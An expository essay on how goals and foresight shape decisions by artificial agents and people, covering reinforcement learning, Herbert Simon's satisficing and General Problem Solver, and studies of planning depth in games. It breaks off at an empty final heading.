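# Goals and Foresight in Artificial Agents, and the Delegation of Decisions to Them

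## What do "goal" and "foresight" mean for an artificial agent?

An artificial agent is a computer system that observes an environment and chooses actions that affect it. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that use software tools to complete a job are examples. Most get their goals from people, either from a designer who writes a scoring rule or from a user who types an instruction. People now give these agents longer-term decisions and less specific instructions, so it matters how a goal affects an agent's decisions and what the agent can still do without one. Most of the terms for discussing this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

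### A robot in three rooms

A simple example of an artificial agent is a small robot in a building with an office, a kitchen and a store room. A door connects each pair of rooms, so the robot can go round clockwise (office, kitchen, store room) or anticlockwise. It starts in the office, and there is a cup in the kitchen. At each step the robot takes one of four actions: move one room clockwise, move one room anticlockwise, pick up or put down the cup, or wait.

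The robot is the agent, and the rooms, doors and cup are part of its environment. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the boundary between agent and environment where the agent's control ends, so even the robot's motors and battery belong to the environment. The state is everything that affects what can happen next, which here is the robot's room and the cup's position. The robot can be in any of three rooms, and the cup can be in any of those rooms or in the gripper, so there are twelve possible states. An observation usually reveals only part of the state. For example, the camera does not show the cup from the office. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far.

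An agent uses its world model to predict the results of its actions. For this robot, the model might predict that the clockwise door out of the office leads to the kitchen 95% of the time and sticks the other 5%. In symbols, the model gives p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to make the total large over time. The textbook's example is a robot that collects empty cans, with a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever it runs its battery flat and has to be rescued. Recharging earns no reward at the time, but it can be the better choice when the battery is low.

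Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the reward function and the policy depend on the task, but the dynamics of the environment do not. For example, the clockwise door leads to the kitchen regardless of why the robot is going there.

### Foresight in three parts

Foresight means using predictions about later consequences to choose what to do now. Its three parts are prediction, projection and ranking. Prediction covers a single step, and projection extends it by feeding each predicted state back into the world model to get the next. With four actions, the robot has 4⁴ = 256 possible four-step sequences, and only one (clockwise, pick up, clockwise, put down) leaves the cup in the store room. An agent that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to pick up the cup.

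Ranking uses the goal to compare the projected futures and select one. If the goal is a cup in the store room, that one sequence ranks first. If the goal is to save the battery, four waits rank first. The 256 futures are the same in both cases.

*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot planner with this division. In one simulated test, the planner takes twelve candidate movements, predicts a video-like representation of what would follow from each, and scores each prediction by its similarity to a written instruction. The robot then carries out the movement whose predicted future matches best. A new instruction changes the scores but not the predictions. On 288 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions and images, the planner succeeded 87% of the time. When the team replaced the predicted futures with the true ones, success rose to 93%, so prediction errors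 account for roughly half of the failures, and ranking and execution for the rest.

Planning one's own actions requires more than forecasting events. "Somebody usually washes the cup at ten" is a forecast, and the robot could learn it by watching. To plan, it must also be able to predict what would happen if it took a particular action. Zhu accordingly distinguishes between models that predict the next observation using only past observations and models that also take a proposed action as input. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained both kinds in turn. They trained the first on more than a million hours of internet video, with no separate record of anyone's actions. It became good at anticipating what a person in a kitchen would do next, scoring 39.7 on a measure of how often the right answer is among five guesses. To make robot arms move, though, they had to train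 a further predictor on up to 62 hours of robot recordings that included the arm's movements, and then supply a goal.

A single system can also be much better at one of these abilities than the other. In *Thinking Ahead*, Gong, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models on driving scenes. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 93% of questions about coming lane changes correctly, but only 21% of questions about what would follow if the car made a manoeuvre it had not made. The first figure is probably inflated because cars mostly keep to their lane, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5. Still, accuracy about what will happen is poor evidence of accuracy about what would happen if the car acted differently. *Thinking Ahead* divides foresight much as above, into modelling the situation, simulating what follows and evaluating the results against an objective, and it also places the objective in the last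 part.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) raise a serious objection to this placement in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. They argue that goals shape the description of the world before any ranking begins. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road needs to represent which cars are taxis and which are free. The three-room example supports their argument. Its twelve states leave out the colour of the cup and whether the floor is wet, because the example is about moving a cup.

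The goal is therefore used only in the ranking, after somebody has decided what counts as a state. How much that decision limits the possible goals depends on how broad the description of states is. A model trained on a million hours of varied video can be used for many goals that its builders never considered. But Assran and colleagues designed their model to ignore details that are hard to predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, so it would be poorly suited to any goal that concerned leaves.

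### Three ways to write down a goal

The simplest form of goal is a target state. For the V-JEPA 2 planner, it is a photograph of the desired result, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to it. Li and colleagues note that this is inconvenient because someone must have the photograph before the robot acts, and a single pick-and-place task needed two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. A target state also does little to distinguish between ways of missing it. If a robot is meant to take a cup to the store room, it fails whether it leaves the cup in the kitchen or smashes it. Distance from a photograph does rank these failures, but according to how they look.

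A reward function can assign a number to each outcome, such as 1 for delivering the cup, 0 for leaving it alone and −10 for breaking it. Computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them but lose the game, so the textbook advice is to reward only what the designer wants achieved and let the agent work out how to achieve it.

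In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward function on states and actions. One of their examples, "always move the same direction", applies to the three rooms. Suppose the robot must patrol forever, in either direction, without turning back. If a reward function made both circuits optimal, the clockwise and anticlockwise doors in every room would have to be worth the same, since each begins an optimal circuit. A robot that went clockwise out of the office and anticlockwise out of the kitchen, shuttling between the two rooms, would then score as well as one that patrolled properly. So any reward function that makes both circuits optimal also makes this shuttling optimal.

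A designer can get around this limit by adding the robot's last direction to the state and rewarding the robot for repeating that direction. The limit therefore applies to rewards under a given description of the world, and richer descriptions take more memory. Amir and colleagues note that the number of states can grow exponentially for tasks that involve many places and time limits.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a goal reduces to a reward function. They start from preferences over histories, meaning whole sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. The reduction works if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory:

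- The agent can compare any two prospects, if only to be indifferent between them.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- Mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison does not change the order.
- For any prospect ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it.

The fifth condition is that putting the same step t in front of two futures may change the difference in their worth only by shrinking it by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The worth u of a history h with t in front of it is then u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h), where r(t) is the reward for that step. The patrol breaks this condition. Before the robot sets off, "clockwise from now on" and "anticlockwise from now on" are equally good. Putting one clockwise step in front of each makes the anticlockwise future a failure, so the difference between them grows from zero. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement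 Learning* (2024) disputes a different condition, comparability. If two aims are incomparable, as some philosophers believe justice and mercy are, a single number misrepresents them, and the paper recommends being open to other ways of expressing goals.

Amir and colleagues offer one such language, which keeps preferences over courses of experience but doesn't require them to reduce to a reward. They define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, because the same policy can produce different experiences on different days. All the distributions that a goal ranks equally form one "telic state", from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. Suppose six routes lead from home to a park. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all six belong to a single telic state. If the same person also wants coffee, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that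 do not. In these terms, the patrol goal is to prefer whichever policy is more likely to produce a walk without a reversal. Learning then means adjusting the policy until the experiences it produces are statistically close to the preferred telic state.

This is the most general of the three forms, since maximising a reward is one special case of it. So far it is mainly a theoretical proposal. The worked example of learning is a choice between two levers, and the claim that such agents would learn long, sparsely rewarded tasks faster is still a prediction. The mathematics also has an unresolved problem. Real agents cannot detect arbitrarily small differences, so Amir and colleagues treat two distributions as equivalent when their chances of success differ by less than some threshold. With a threshold of five percentage points, 50% is equivalent to 54% and 54% to 58%, but 50% is not equivalent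 to 58%, so the experiences can no longer be divided into separate classes.

The account also partly explains where goals come from. An agent with limited capacity to change its behaviour should favour goals whose telic states are all within its reach. Early in a chess game, for example, controlling the centre is a more useful goal than checkmate. But the procedure starts from the agent's current goal and inserts intermediate steps, so it explains subgoals but not the original preference. An agent with no preferences would have only one telic state, containing everything. It could predict and project as well as any other agent, but it would have no reason to go through one door rather than another.

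### What "no external goal" can mean

It is not obvious what makes a goal external. The textbook treats reward as outside the agent, even when a circuit inside the robot computes it, because reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that computes its own rewards by comparing its state with an internal goal. Both descriptions could fit the same machine. Knowing where the reward is computed does not tell us who chose what to reward. People also use the phrase "no external goal" for at least three different situations.

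**No task in the instructions.** Suppose somebody switches the robot on and gives it no order. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone? (2025)* sets up this situation with language-model agents. These agents have no assignment, but their training has already made some continuations more likely than others. Developers train language models to predict text and then usually adjust them with further training, including reinforcement learning.

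An agent can learn without any reward. The robot wanders about and records where the doors lead, and nobody scores it. Among working systems, Assran and colleagues used no task-specific reward, and Li and colleagues trained their model on recordings without filtering out the failures. Both systems minimised prediction error, an objective that their designers chose but that does not rank outcomes as better or worse. Both received a goal later, when it was time to act. The idle language-model agent is the opposite case, because it may have had plenty of reward in training but has no task now. Some designers replace the missing reward with an intrinsic objective, a score that the agent computes from its own experience, such as a measure of novelty.

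Artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, comes closest to producing agents without any objective from a designer. In *Computational Life* (2024), researchers at Google and the University of Chicago let random programs interact and modify one another in an environment with no explicit measure of fitness, and programs that copy themselves tended to appear. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recasts Atari games and robot-control problems in terms of survival and self-replication, and reports complex behaviour without any reward.

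This last situation may never fully occur. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) records the objection that the programmer always has to design some part of reproduction in advance. The experiments give this objection some support. In one minimal programming language that permits self-copying programs, none had appeared, so the choice of language matters a great deal, and someone who turns an Atari game into a struggle for survival has to decide what counts as dying. So a system can lack an explicit objective, but its builder's choices always shape it. Survival is also not a goal in the sense used here, because although selection favours programs that copy themselves, a program can be copied without using any ranking of outcomes.

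If an agent has no instructions, running it shows what its training has disposed it to do. If an agent learned without reward, the questions are how much planning it can complete before it is given a goal, and whether a score of its own can replace a goal. If a designer's choices shape every built system, it is unclear in what sense a goal could be the system's own, or how much of the ranking a person should fix before handing over a decision. The three-room robot also makes these questions look easier than they are, because it can check all 256 of its futures one by one. At ten steps it would face more than a million, and no person or machine can check every possible future in a real decision. Herbert Simon started from that limit in the 1950s, when he set out to explain how people and computers decide.

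## How did Herbert Simon explain decisions by people and machines?

In the early 1950s, most economic theory described a decision-maker called "economic man", who knew his options and what each would lead to, ranked the results consistently, and could always calculate which option was best. Herbert Simon, a political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh who had started out studying city governments, wanted to replace this figure. People, animals and machines decide with limited knowledge and limited computation, and he wanted a theory that started from those limits. His approach became known as bounded rationality.

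### Good enough instead of best

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) begins with the classical theory, which requires a set of possible actions, a set of possible outcomes, and a pay-off V(s) for each outcome s. The decider must also know which outcomes each action a can lead to and, in the usual version, the probability P_a(s) of each. In the terms used for the three-room robot, this is a world model plus a reward function. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected pay-off, the sum of V(s)·P_a(s) over the action's possible outcomes. A more cautious rule, max-min, is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome has the highest pay-off, regardless of the probabilities.

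Either way, the decider must attach a pay-off to every outcome, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences, and must be able to compare any two pay-offs. Simon saw no evidence that people can do this in a situation of any complexity. He admitted that the unconscious might do it better than the conscious mind, but nobody had shown that. He estimated that the next sixteen moves from a middle-game chess position (eight by each player) can go about 10²⁴ different ways.

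Simon's main simplification was to reduce pay-offs to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The decider first identifies some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action that can lead only to those outcomes, and takes the first one found. Simon later called this satisficing. The threshold between the two values is the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. A chess player using this method looks for a line of play that leads to a clearly won position and checks only the replies that might spoil it. When Simon tried it on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

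Two positions are a small sample, and satisficing reduces search in chess only if enough of the positions that are really won also look won to the player. Satisficing therefore relies on the decider's ability to recognise a good result.

Classing outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory also seems to throw information away. Simon's example was a homeowner who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory, although $25,000 is plainly better than $16,000. One of his answers was that sellers often get offers one at a time and have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller then needs a threshold, and can calculate the best one by working backwards from a deadline. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000, and the seller must accept whatever comes on the third day. The third day's offer is worth $16,000 on average, so on the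 second day the seller should refuse anything lower. A seller who refuses the first day's offer will therefore get about $17,300 on average, so on the first day the seller should accept only $20,000.

Real sellers don't know the probability of every offer on every remaining day, which this calculation requires. Simon's seller starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price until somebody meets it. More generally, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so in the long run the search tends to end with a choice. A more persistent decision-maker keeps the same aspiration level and looks for new options instead. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could compute. They were very reluctant to choose from the given options and tried to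 invent safer ones.

An economist could reply that satisficing is just maximising with the cost of search included. Simon accepted that there would be an optimal amount of searching if pay-offs and search costs could be measured on one scale. But he argued that the decider generally does not know those costs, and that working them out would be another difficult decision.

The two-valued pay-off also helps when a person cares about several things. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and accept the first job that meets them all, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. In Bowling and colleagues' analysis, goals can be reduced to a single reward only if the agent can compare any two prospects, but a satisficer can act without that ability.

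In 1955 Simon described his evidence as "casual empiricism". The economist Milton Friedman had argued that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic if its predictions are good enough. Simon replied in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), that the usual predictions are not evidence for maximising over other decision rules. For example, people generally buy less of something when its price rises, but the economist Gary Becker had shown that many decision rules, including quite irrational ones, produce this pattern because a price rise changes what people can afford.

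If total sales look the same under many rules, they are not evidence that people satisfice either. Simon therefore wanted researchers to watch individual decisions directly, second by second if necessary. He also pointed out that practical decision-makers have to simplify, either by finding the best answer for a simplified world or by accepting a good enough answer for a more realistic one.

### A hungry animal in a maze

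Simon's 1955 paper concerned the decision-maker, and he promised a sequel about the environment. In that sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), he asked how much foresight an animal needs to stay alive. He reused the paper's maze in his only short story, reprinted in Club Troppo's *A short story by Herbert Simon* (2020).

The animal moves through a maze in which d paths lead on from every point. A share p of the points, scattered at random, hold food. The animal can see v moves ahead and can always find its way to food it sees. It starves if it makes H moves without eating.

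Each move brings d^v new points into view at the edge of its vision. The chance that none of them holds food is (1−p) multiplied by itself d^v times. The animal needs v moves to reach any food it sees, so it has H−v moves in which to spot some. Its chance of starving before its next meal is therefore

(1−p)^((H−v)·d^v).

This leaves out whatever the animal can see before its first move, which would lower the results slightly. With ten paths at each point, food at one point in 10,000 and 50 moves between meals, the formula gives:

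| Moves ahead the animal can see | New points in view per move | Chance of starving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 62% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 10,000 | about 1 in 10²⁰ |

In Simon's example, the animal could see three moves ahead and had 100 moves to find food. He put its chance of starving at about one in 10,000, though the formula gives about one in 22,000. An animal that wandered at random and noticed food only on reaching it would find a meal within 100 moves about 1% of the time.

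The third move of foresight is extremely valuable. An animal that saw only two moves ahead would have to survive 472 moves without food, instead of 50, to be as safe as one that saw three. The fourth move still matters in the long run, because the animal faces the risk of starving again after every meal. At 0.9% each time, an animal that saw three moves ahead would starve after about 110 meals on average, while one that saw four would practically never starve. An animal that could see the entire maze would be hardly any safer than one that saw four moves ahead, so it would gain very little from being economic man.

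How much foresight is enough depends on the environment. If one point in 100 held food, an animal that could see only one move ahead would starve less than 1% of the time. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of Simon's model, also shows that vision matters where resources are relatively rare.

Survival improves so much between two moves of vision and three because paths in Simon's maze branch and never rejoin, so each extra move of vision multiplies the number of new points by ten. The gain is much smaller on open ground, where paths constantly rejoin. If an animal on a square grid sees every cell within v steps, diagonals included, a non-diagonal step reveals only 2v+1 new cells, which is five for v=2 and seven for v=3. With the same food and stamina, its chance of starving would fall only from about 98% to about 97%. Extra foresight therefore helps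 most when each step leads to many separate outcomes and a few of them are much better than the rest.

The formula also assumes that looking ahead takes no effort and is always accurate. An agent that sees four moves ahead instead of three has to take in ten times as many new points per move. If it has to compute each predicted state, every extra state takes more computation, and its errors can accumulate from step to step.

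The animal has a very modest goal, which is to get enough food. Once it has eaten, it does not have to compare one meal with another. Simon extended the model to an animal that has several needs, such as food and water, and can attend to whichever is running low. It never has to combine these needs into a single score. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life* (1991), Simon summarised the paper as a model of how an organism could meet many needs at a satisfactory level and survive.

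### The General Problem Solver

Simon learned to program in the summer of 1954, on IBM's first stored-program computer, and soon began to think of people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. With Allen Newell, his main collaborator, he wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. Holme and Tsvetkova describe in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) how Simon and Newell presented it at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which is usually considered the beginning of artificial intelligence as a field. They then wrote the General Problem Solver, a program meant to simulate human reasoning in general.

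The General Problem Solver works with three types of goal: transform one object into another, reduce a difference between two objects, and apply an operator (an action or rule) to an object. Each can create further goals of the other types. Suppose the task is the one from the three rooms, where the robot is in the office, the cup is in the kitchen, and the cup has to end up in the store room. The method, called means-ends analysis, would go as follows:

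1. The program compares the present state with the target and finds a difference, which is that the cup is in the wrong room.
2. It looks up that difference in a table of which actions change what. Putting the cup down somewhere else would change the cup's room.
3. It tries to apply "put down" in the store room. That action requires the robot to be holding the cup, and the robot is not, so the program has a new difference to reduce.
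4. "Pick up" would remove this difference, but the robot must be in the kitchen first. Moving clockwise gets it there, and nothing prevents that move.
5. The program moves the robot clockwise and picks up the cup. It then returns to "put down" and finds that the robot is in the wrong room, so it moves clockwise again and puts down the cup. The next comparison finds no difference, and the program stops.

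The General Problem Solver finds the right sequence without listing the other 255 because it uses the goal to choose which actions to consider. At each step, it selects these actions based on a difference between the present state and the target. Without a target there is no difference to look up, so the program cannot take even the first step. A planner that predicts many futures and then scores them relies much less on the goal, since it could still list those futures without one.

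The programmers also have to decide which differences to look for, which actions affect them and which differences to tackle first. A poor table can make a problem much harder. In some puzzles, for instance, the solver must undo part of its progress to reach the solution, and a program that accepts only moves that reduce the differences would get stuck.

To compare the program with people, Newell and Simon asked students to think aloud as they solved logic puzzles. Each student received a starting formula and a set of rules for rewriting it, and had to choose which rules to apply to reach a target formula. The researchers then compared the transcript with the program's record of its goals and steps. In a case they published in 1961, much of the student's talk followed the program's pattern of noticing a difference, choosing a rule that would change it, and finding that the rule did not yet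 fit. There were also mismatches, such as when the student went back to correct an earlier step, for which the program had no equivalent.

This was the second-by-second observation that Simon wanted from economists. It is good evidence that means-ends analysis is one way people solve such puzzles, since the transcript could easily have shown something else. It does not show how common the method is outside puzzles, where nobody supplies a target formula. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, also object that the computer came first and shaped the theory, so that features of the machine were attributed to the mind. Simon wrote that because computers do one thing at a time, it was natural to suppose that people did too.

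When Gigerenzer and Goldstein put this argument to him, Simon largely agreed. He added that only people who already thought of humans as processors of information would have seen the computer in that way. But he refused to call the idea of the mind as a computer a metaphor. He regarded his programs as psychological theories, equal in standing to the equations of physics. If he was right, the origin of the theory does not matter much, and its success depends on how well the programs match what people do.

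### Routine decisions and new ones

Simon announced the new programs to the Operations Research Society of America in 1957. Its members used mathematics to improve stock levels, delivery routes and the like. Simon and Newell wanted to show them how to go beyond problems that the two men called well structured. A problem is well structured if numbers can describe it, a definite objective ranks the possible answers, and a known procedure can compute the best one. Deciding how many spare parts to keep in a warehouse can be such a problem. Deciding what new product a company should develop is usually ill structured, partly because nobody can say exactly what would count as the best answer.

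In the same address, Simon said there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and he predicted that within ten years most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. His description of machines drew an objection from Richard Bellman, the mathematician who had introduced dynamic programming, a way of solving multi-step problems that can work backwards from the last step, as the house seller's calculation does. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Bellman thought it irresponsible to use such words about machines without carefully defining them. Simon and Newell answered that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

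Bellman had a point, because the reply gives no test of whether a machine is thinking. The programs were also weaker evidence about ill-structured problems than the announcement suggested. The logic puzzles lacked structure in one way, since no simple procedure led straight to the answer, but the starting formula, the rules and the target were all exact. Newell and Simon had shown that a machine could search for a way to reach a precise goal, but most of the problems they hoped to tackle next had no precise goal.

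In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon drew a related distinction for managers. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is routine and the organisation has worked out a definite procedure for it, as with reordering office supplies. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is new, unstructured or unusually important, so that no ready-made procedure will do. His example was Eisenhower's decision to launch the D-Day landings. These are the ends of a scale, and a decision can move along it. For example, a shop's manager has to think about the first refund request, but a clerk can handle the hundredth by applying a rule.

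Programmed and nonprogrammed decisions differ in how much of the thinking somebody has already done, not in whether a person or a computer makes them. Clerks made programmed decisions long before computers existed, and Simon expected programs like the General Problem Solver to help with nonprogrammed ones. A clerk can follow a refund procedure without knowing what refunds are for, because whoever wrote it has already considered that. A person or program making a nonprogrammed decision has to rely on a general ability to solve problems, and in Newell and Simon's programs that ability always needed a goal to start from.

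### Designing without final goals

In the second edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1981), Simon added a chapter on social planning, which became chapter 6 in the third edition. In the section "Designing without final goals", he questions whether people who plan for a city or a country can have an ultimate goal.

Simon argued that planners can predict the near effects of a plan fairly well, but that their predictions get rapidly worse further into the future, partly because later people will respond to the plan in their own ways. Planners reliably produce only the situation in which the next decision-makers start. Simon concluded that so-called final goals are really criteria for choosing which starting conditions to leave to successors.

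The successors may also want different things, partly because of what the plan has led them to experience. Simon had made the same point about a single organism in 1955, writing that "it doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". In the later book he compared long-term design to oil painting, in which each new patch of colour gives the painter new ideas. A planner who fixed the final goal in advance would be relying on preferences that the plan was likely to change.

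Simon concluded that planners should leave their successors as many alternatives as possible and avoid commitments that nobody can undo. He also concluded that planners should pass on more knowledge and a greater capacity for new experience.

Simon had already recognized the value of flexibility in his 1951 model of employment, which treated a job as an agreement to settle the tasks later. In the 1955 paper, he also proposed giving each choice a pay-off in two parts, one for the immediate result and one for the position in which it leaves the decider. Having savings is one such position, since savings are useful even to someone who has not yet decided what to buy.

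In *Is H.A. Simon a Theoretician of Decentralized Planning?* (2010), Fiori connects the absence of fixed goals with Simon's work on organisations. No planner can handle all the information in a large plan, so the centre has to break the problem up and let smaller units decide. Those units and the people affected keep adapting to the plan and changing it, so the goals change too. Simon and his co-author James March supported this view with the case of British aircraft production in the Second World War, where central planners delegated decisions to largely self-contained units. Fiori doubts that one wartime economy is a representative test, especially since Simon and March offered it as evidence about planning and markets in general.

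The advice to keep options open also needs some limit. Smallpox eradication was irreversible, but hardly anybody thinks it wronged later generations. A homeowner who refuses every offer keeps the option of selling but never gets any money from it. So a planner still has to judge which options are worth having, which requires some idea of what people will want.

This chapter is consistent with the General Problem Solver if the program handles one stage of a longer process. The program cannot begin until somebody gives it a goal. It then finds a way to reach that goal, and people look at the result and decide what to attempt next. The program does create subgoals, such as getting the robot into the kitchen, but each of them serves the original goal. Similarly, a house seller's aspiration level, the price the seller will accept, can rise or fall, but the seller is still trying to get a good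 price.

A programmer could turn Simon's advice to planners into a goal for a machine by instructing the three-room robot to keep as many future states within reach as it can. The robot would then avoid smashing the cup, because that would put every state with an intact cup permanently out of reach. But it would have no reason to take the cup to the store room. Designing without a final goal still requires a way to rank outcomes, which the programmer would have supplied here.

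In the same chapter, Simon also thought that search could proceed with only very general guidance, such as a preference for what is new or interesting, and that scientific discovery works this way. Such a program would not need a target state, but it would still need a rule for recognising what is interesting. Simon did not explain how a machine could acquire that rule without a programmer.

Simon's fullest account of how a goal might develop during the work is in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), which discusses an architect designing a house. The client's first description leaves most of the requirements open. Working on one part of the design reminds the architect of further requirements, and the client may add others after seeing a sketch. At any moment the architect is working on a fairly well-structured problem, but not the one the client first described. Simon thought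 that a program like the General Problem Solver could do the same if it had a large memory and a way to identify which parts were relevant. The original program had neither, so its goal stayed as the programmers had entered it.

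## What have comparisons of human and machine decisions found since Simon?

Newell and Simon compared a student's transcript with the General Problem Solver's record to find out whether the person and the program reached an answer in the same way. Many later studies have compared results instead, to find out whether people or machines decide better. Answering one question does not answer the other, because a clerk and a calculator can get the same sum right by different methods, and two chess players who think in much the same way can differ greatly in strength.

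### Diagnosis and look-ahead

In *Artificial intelligence and human decision making* (1997), the Paris computer scientist Jean-Charles Pomerol divided decision making into diagnosis and look-ahead. Diagnosis means recognising the current situation, usually by matching it to remembered ones. Look-ahead means working out which situations each action could lead to, how likely they are and which of them the decision maker prefers. A driver who hears a grinding noise and recognises worn brakes has made a diagnosis, but needs look-ahead to decide whether to risk driving home.

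Sometimes diagnosing the situation is enough to decide what to do. *Understanding Human Decision Making* (Pomerol and Adam, 2008) explains that if someone can list every situation that might arise and the right response to each, the decisions can be looked up in a table. Expert systems relied on the same idea, storing specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. In case-based reasoning, a program instead looks for similar past cases and reuses what worked.

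The decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formula for choosing actions based on past cases. The score of an action in problem p is the sum of s(p, q)·u(r) over all the remembered cases in which somebody took that action, where s(p, q) is the similarity between the past problem q and the present one, and u(r) is the value of the result r. Suppose a manager remembers two price cuts. One gained 10 in a very similar market (similarity 0.9), and the other lost 20 in a quite different market (similarity 0.2). Cutting the price again scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 5. Pomerol and Adam criticize the formula because the measure of similarity has to contain all the reasoning about the future. For example, a competitor that has since entered the market will affect the score only if the similarity measure takes competitors into account.

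Pomerol judged in 1997 that AI had done a lot for diagnosis but had paid too little attention to look-ahead. His paper came out in May, the month IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of future positions. But Pomerol thought the main components of look-ahead were uncertainty and preferences, and chess makes both easy because its rules determine the effect of every legal move and define a win.

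People can combine diagnosis and look-ahead even under great pressure. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and emergency nurses and found that they recognised the type of situation, thought of one response and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, rather than devising several options and comparing them. In one case, a firefighter expected his team's hoses to weaken a fire. When they did not, he realised that the team had misjudged where the fire was, and he got everyone out seconds before the ceiling collapsed.

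### How far people look ahead

Board games are useful for studying look-ahead because the rules are exact and researchers can record every move. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a version of four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, far too many for anyone to check.

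Nobody can watch a person's search directly, so the researchers inferred it from the moves. They wrote a program that scores a position by counting patterns such as three in a row, searches ahead along the most promising lines, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. They adjusted its settings for each of 40 players until its choices resembled that player's. The fitted program predicted 41% of the moves the researchers had held back for testing, far more than random guessing would. It also partly predicted how long players took and, in a separate experiment, where they looked.

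The best fit came from a search four to six moves deep, counting both players' moves. Another 30 people played over five sessions, and their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights.

The evidence that planning depth increases with practice is stronger than the evidence for how deep people plan. The program stops searching at random points, and often continues when further search would not change its choice, whereas people seem to stop more sensibly. When the researchers added a rule for stopping early, the estimated depth fell, though it still increased with practice. People's plans are probably also vaguer for later moves than for the first few.

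Beginners seem to search much less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more than 1,000 people on 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. In one study, 238 people read the rules of some of the games and estimated who would win. The researchers compared these estimates with those of a program that looks only one move ahead and plays about six imaginary games against itself. The program accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average estimates, about as much as the noise in the answers allowed. A version that searched about five moves ahead accounted for 65%. The one-move program also generally matched the moves people chose when they played for the first time.

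Practice explains some of the gap between one move and five, but probably not all of it. Van Opheusden and colleagues' players already had an estimated depth of about five moves in their first session of roughly 20 games. The two teams also fitted different programs to different kinds of answer.

In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place the four-in-a-row study in a long debate about whether expertise comes mainly from recognising patterns or from searching ahead. The study suggests that the two are connected. Stronger players were better at reconstructing from memory the patterns that matter for judging a position. If they also recognise those patterns faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper. In Pomerol's terms, better diagnosis would allow deeper look-ahead.

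### Which branches people drop

Anyone searching five moves ahead has to ignore most of the possible lines of play. The program that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted drops moves that lead to low-scoring positions, so it can miss a winning line that begins with such a move.

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) found that people make a similar mistake in a simpler task. Participants moved between six boxes by pressing one of two keys, and each move won or lost points. They had to plan two to eight moves to earn as many points as possible. Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group. In the 70-point group, taking the loss was sometimes worthwhile because it led to a gain of 140.

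People in this group could accept the loss to reach the gain when they had only three moves to plan. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. Huys and colleagues concluded that people stop considering a sequence of moves once they reach a large loss in it. This explained the choices better than a general reluctance to plan far ahead, and the effect remained after the researchers accounted for people disliking losses more than they like equal gains.

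Three moves with two keys give eight possible sequences, and ignoring everything beyond an early loss nearly halves the work of comparing them. But people kept doing this when it lost them points, which suggests that it was a reflex rather than a calculated way to save effort.

### Language models at the same game

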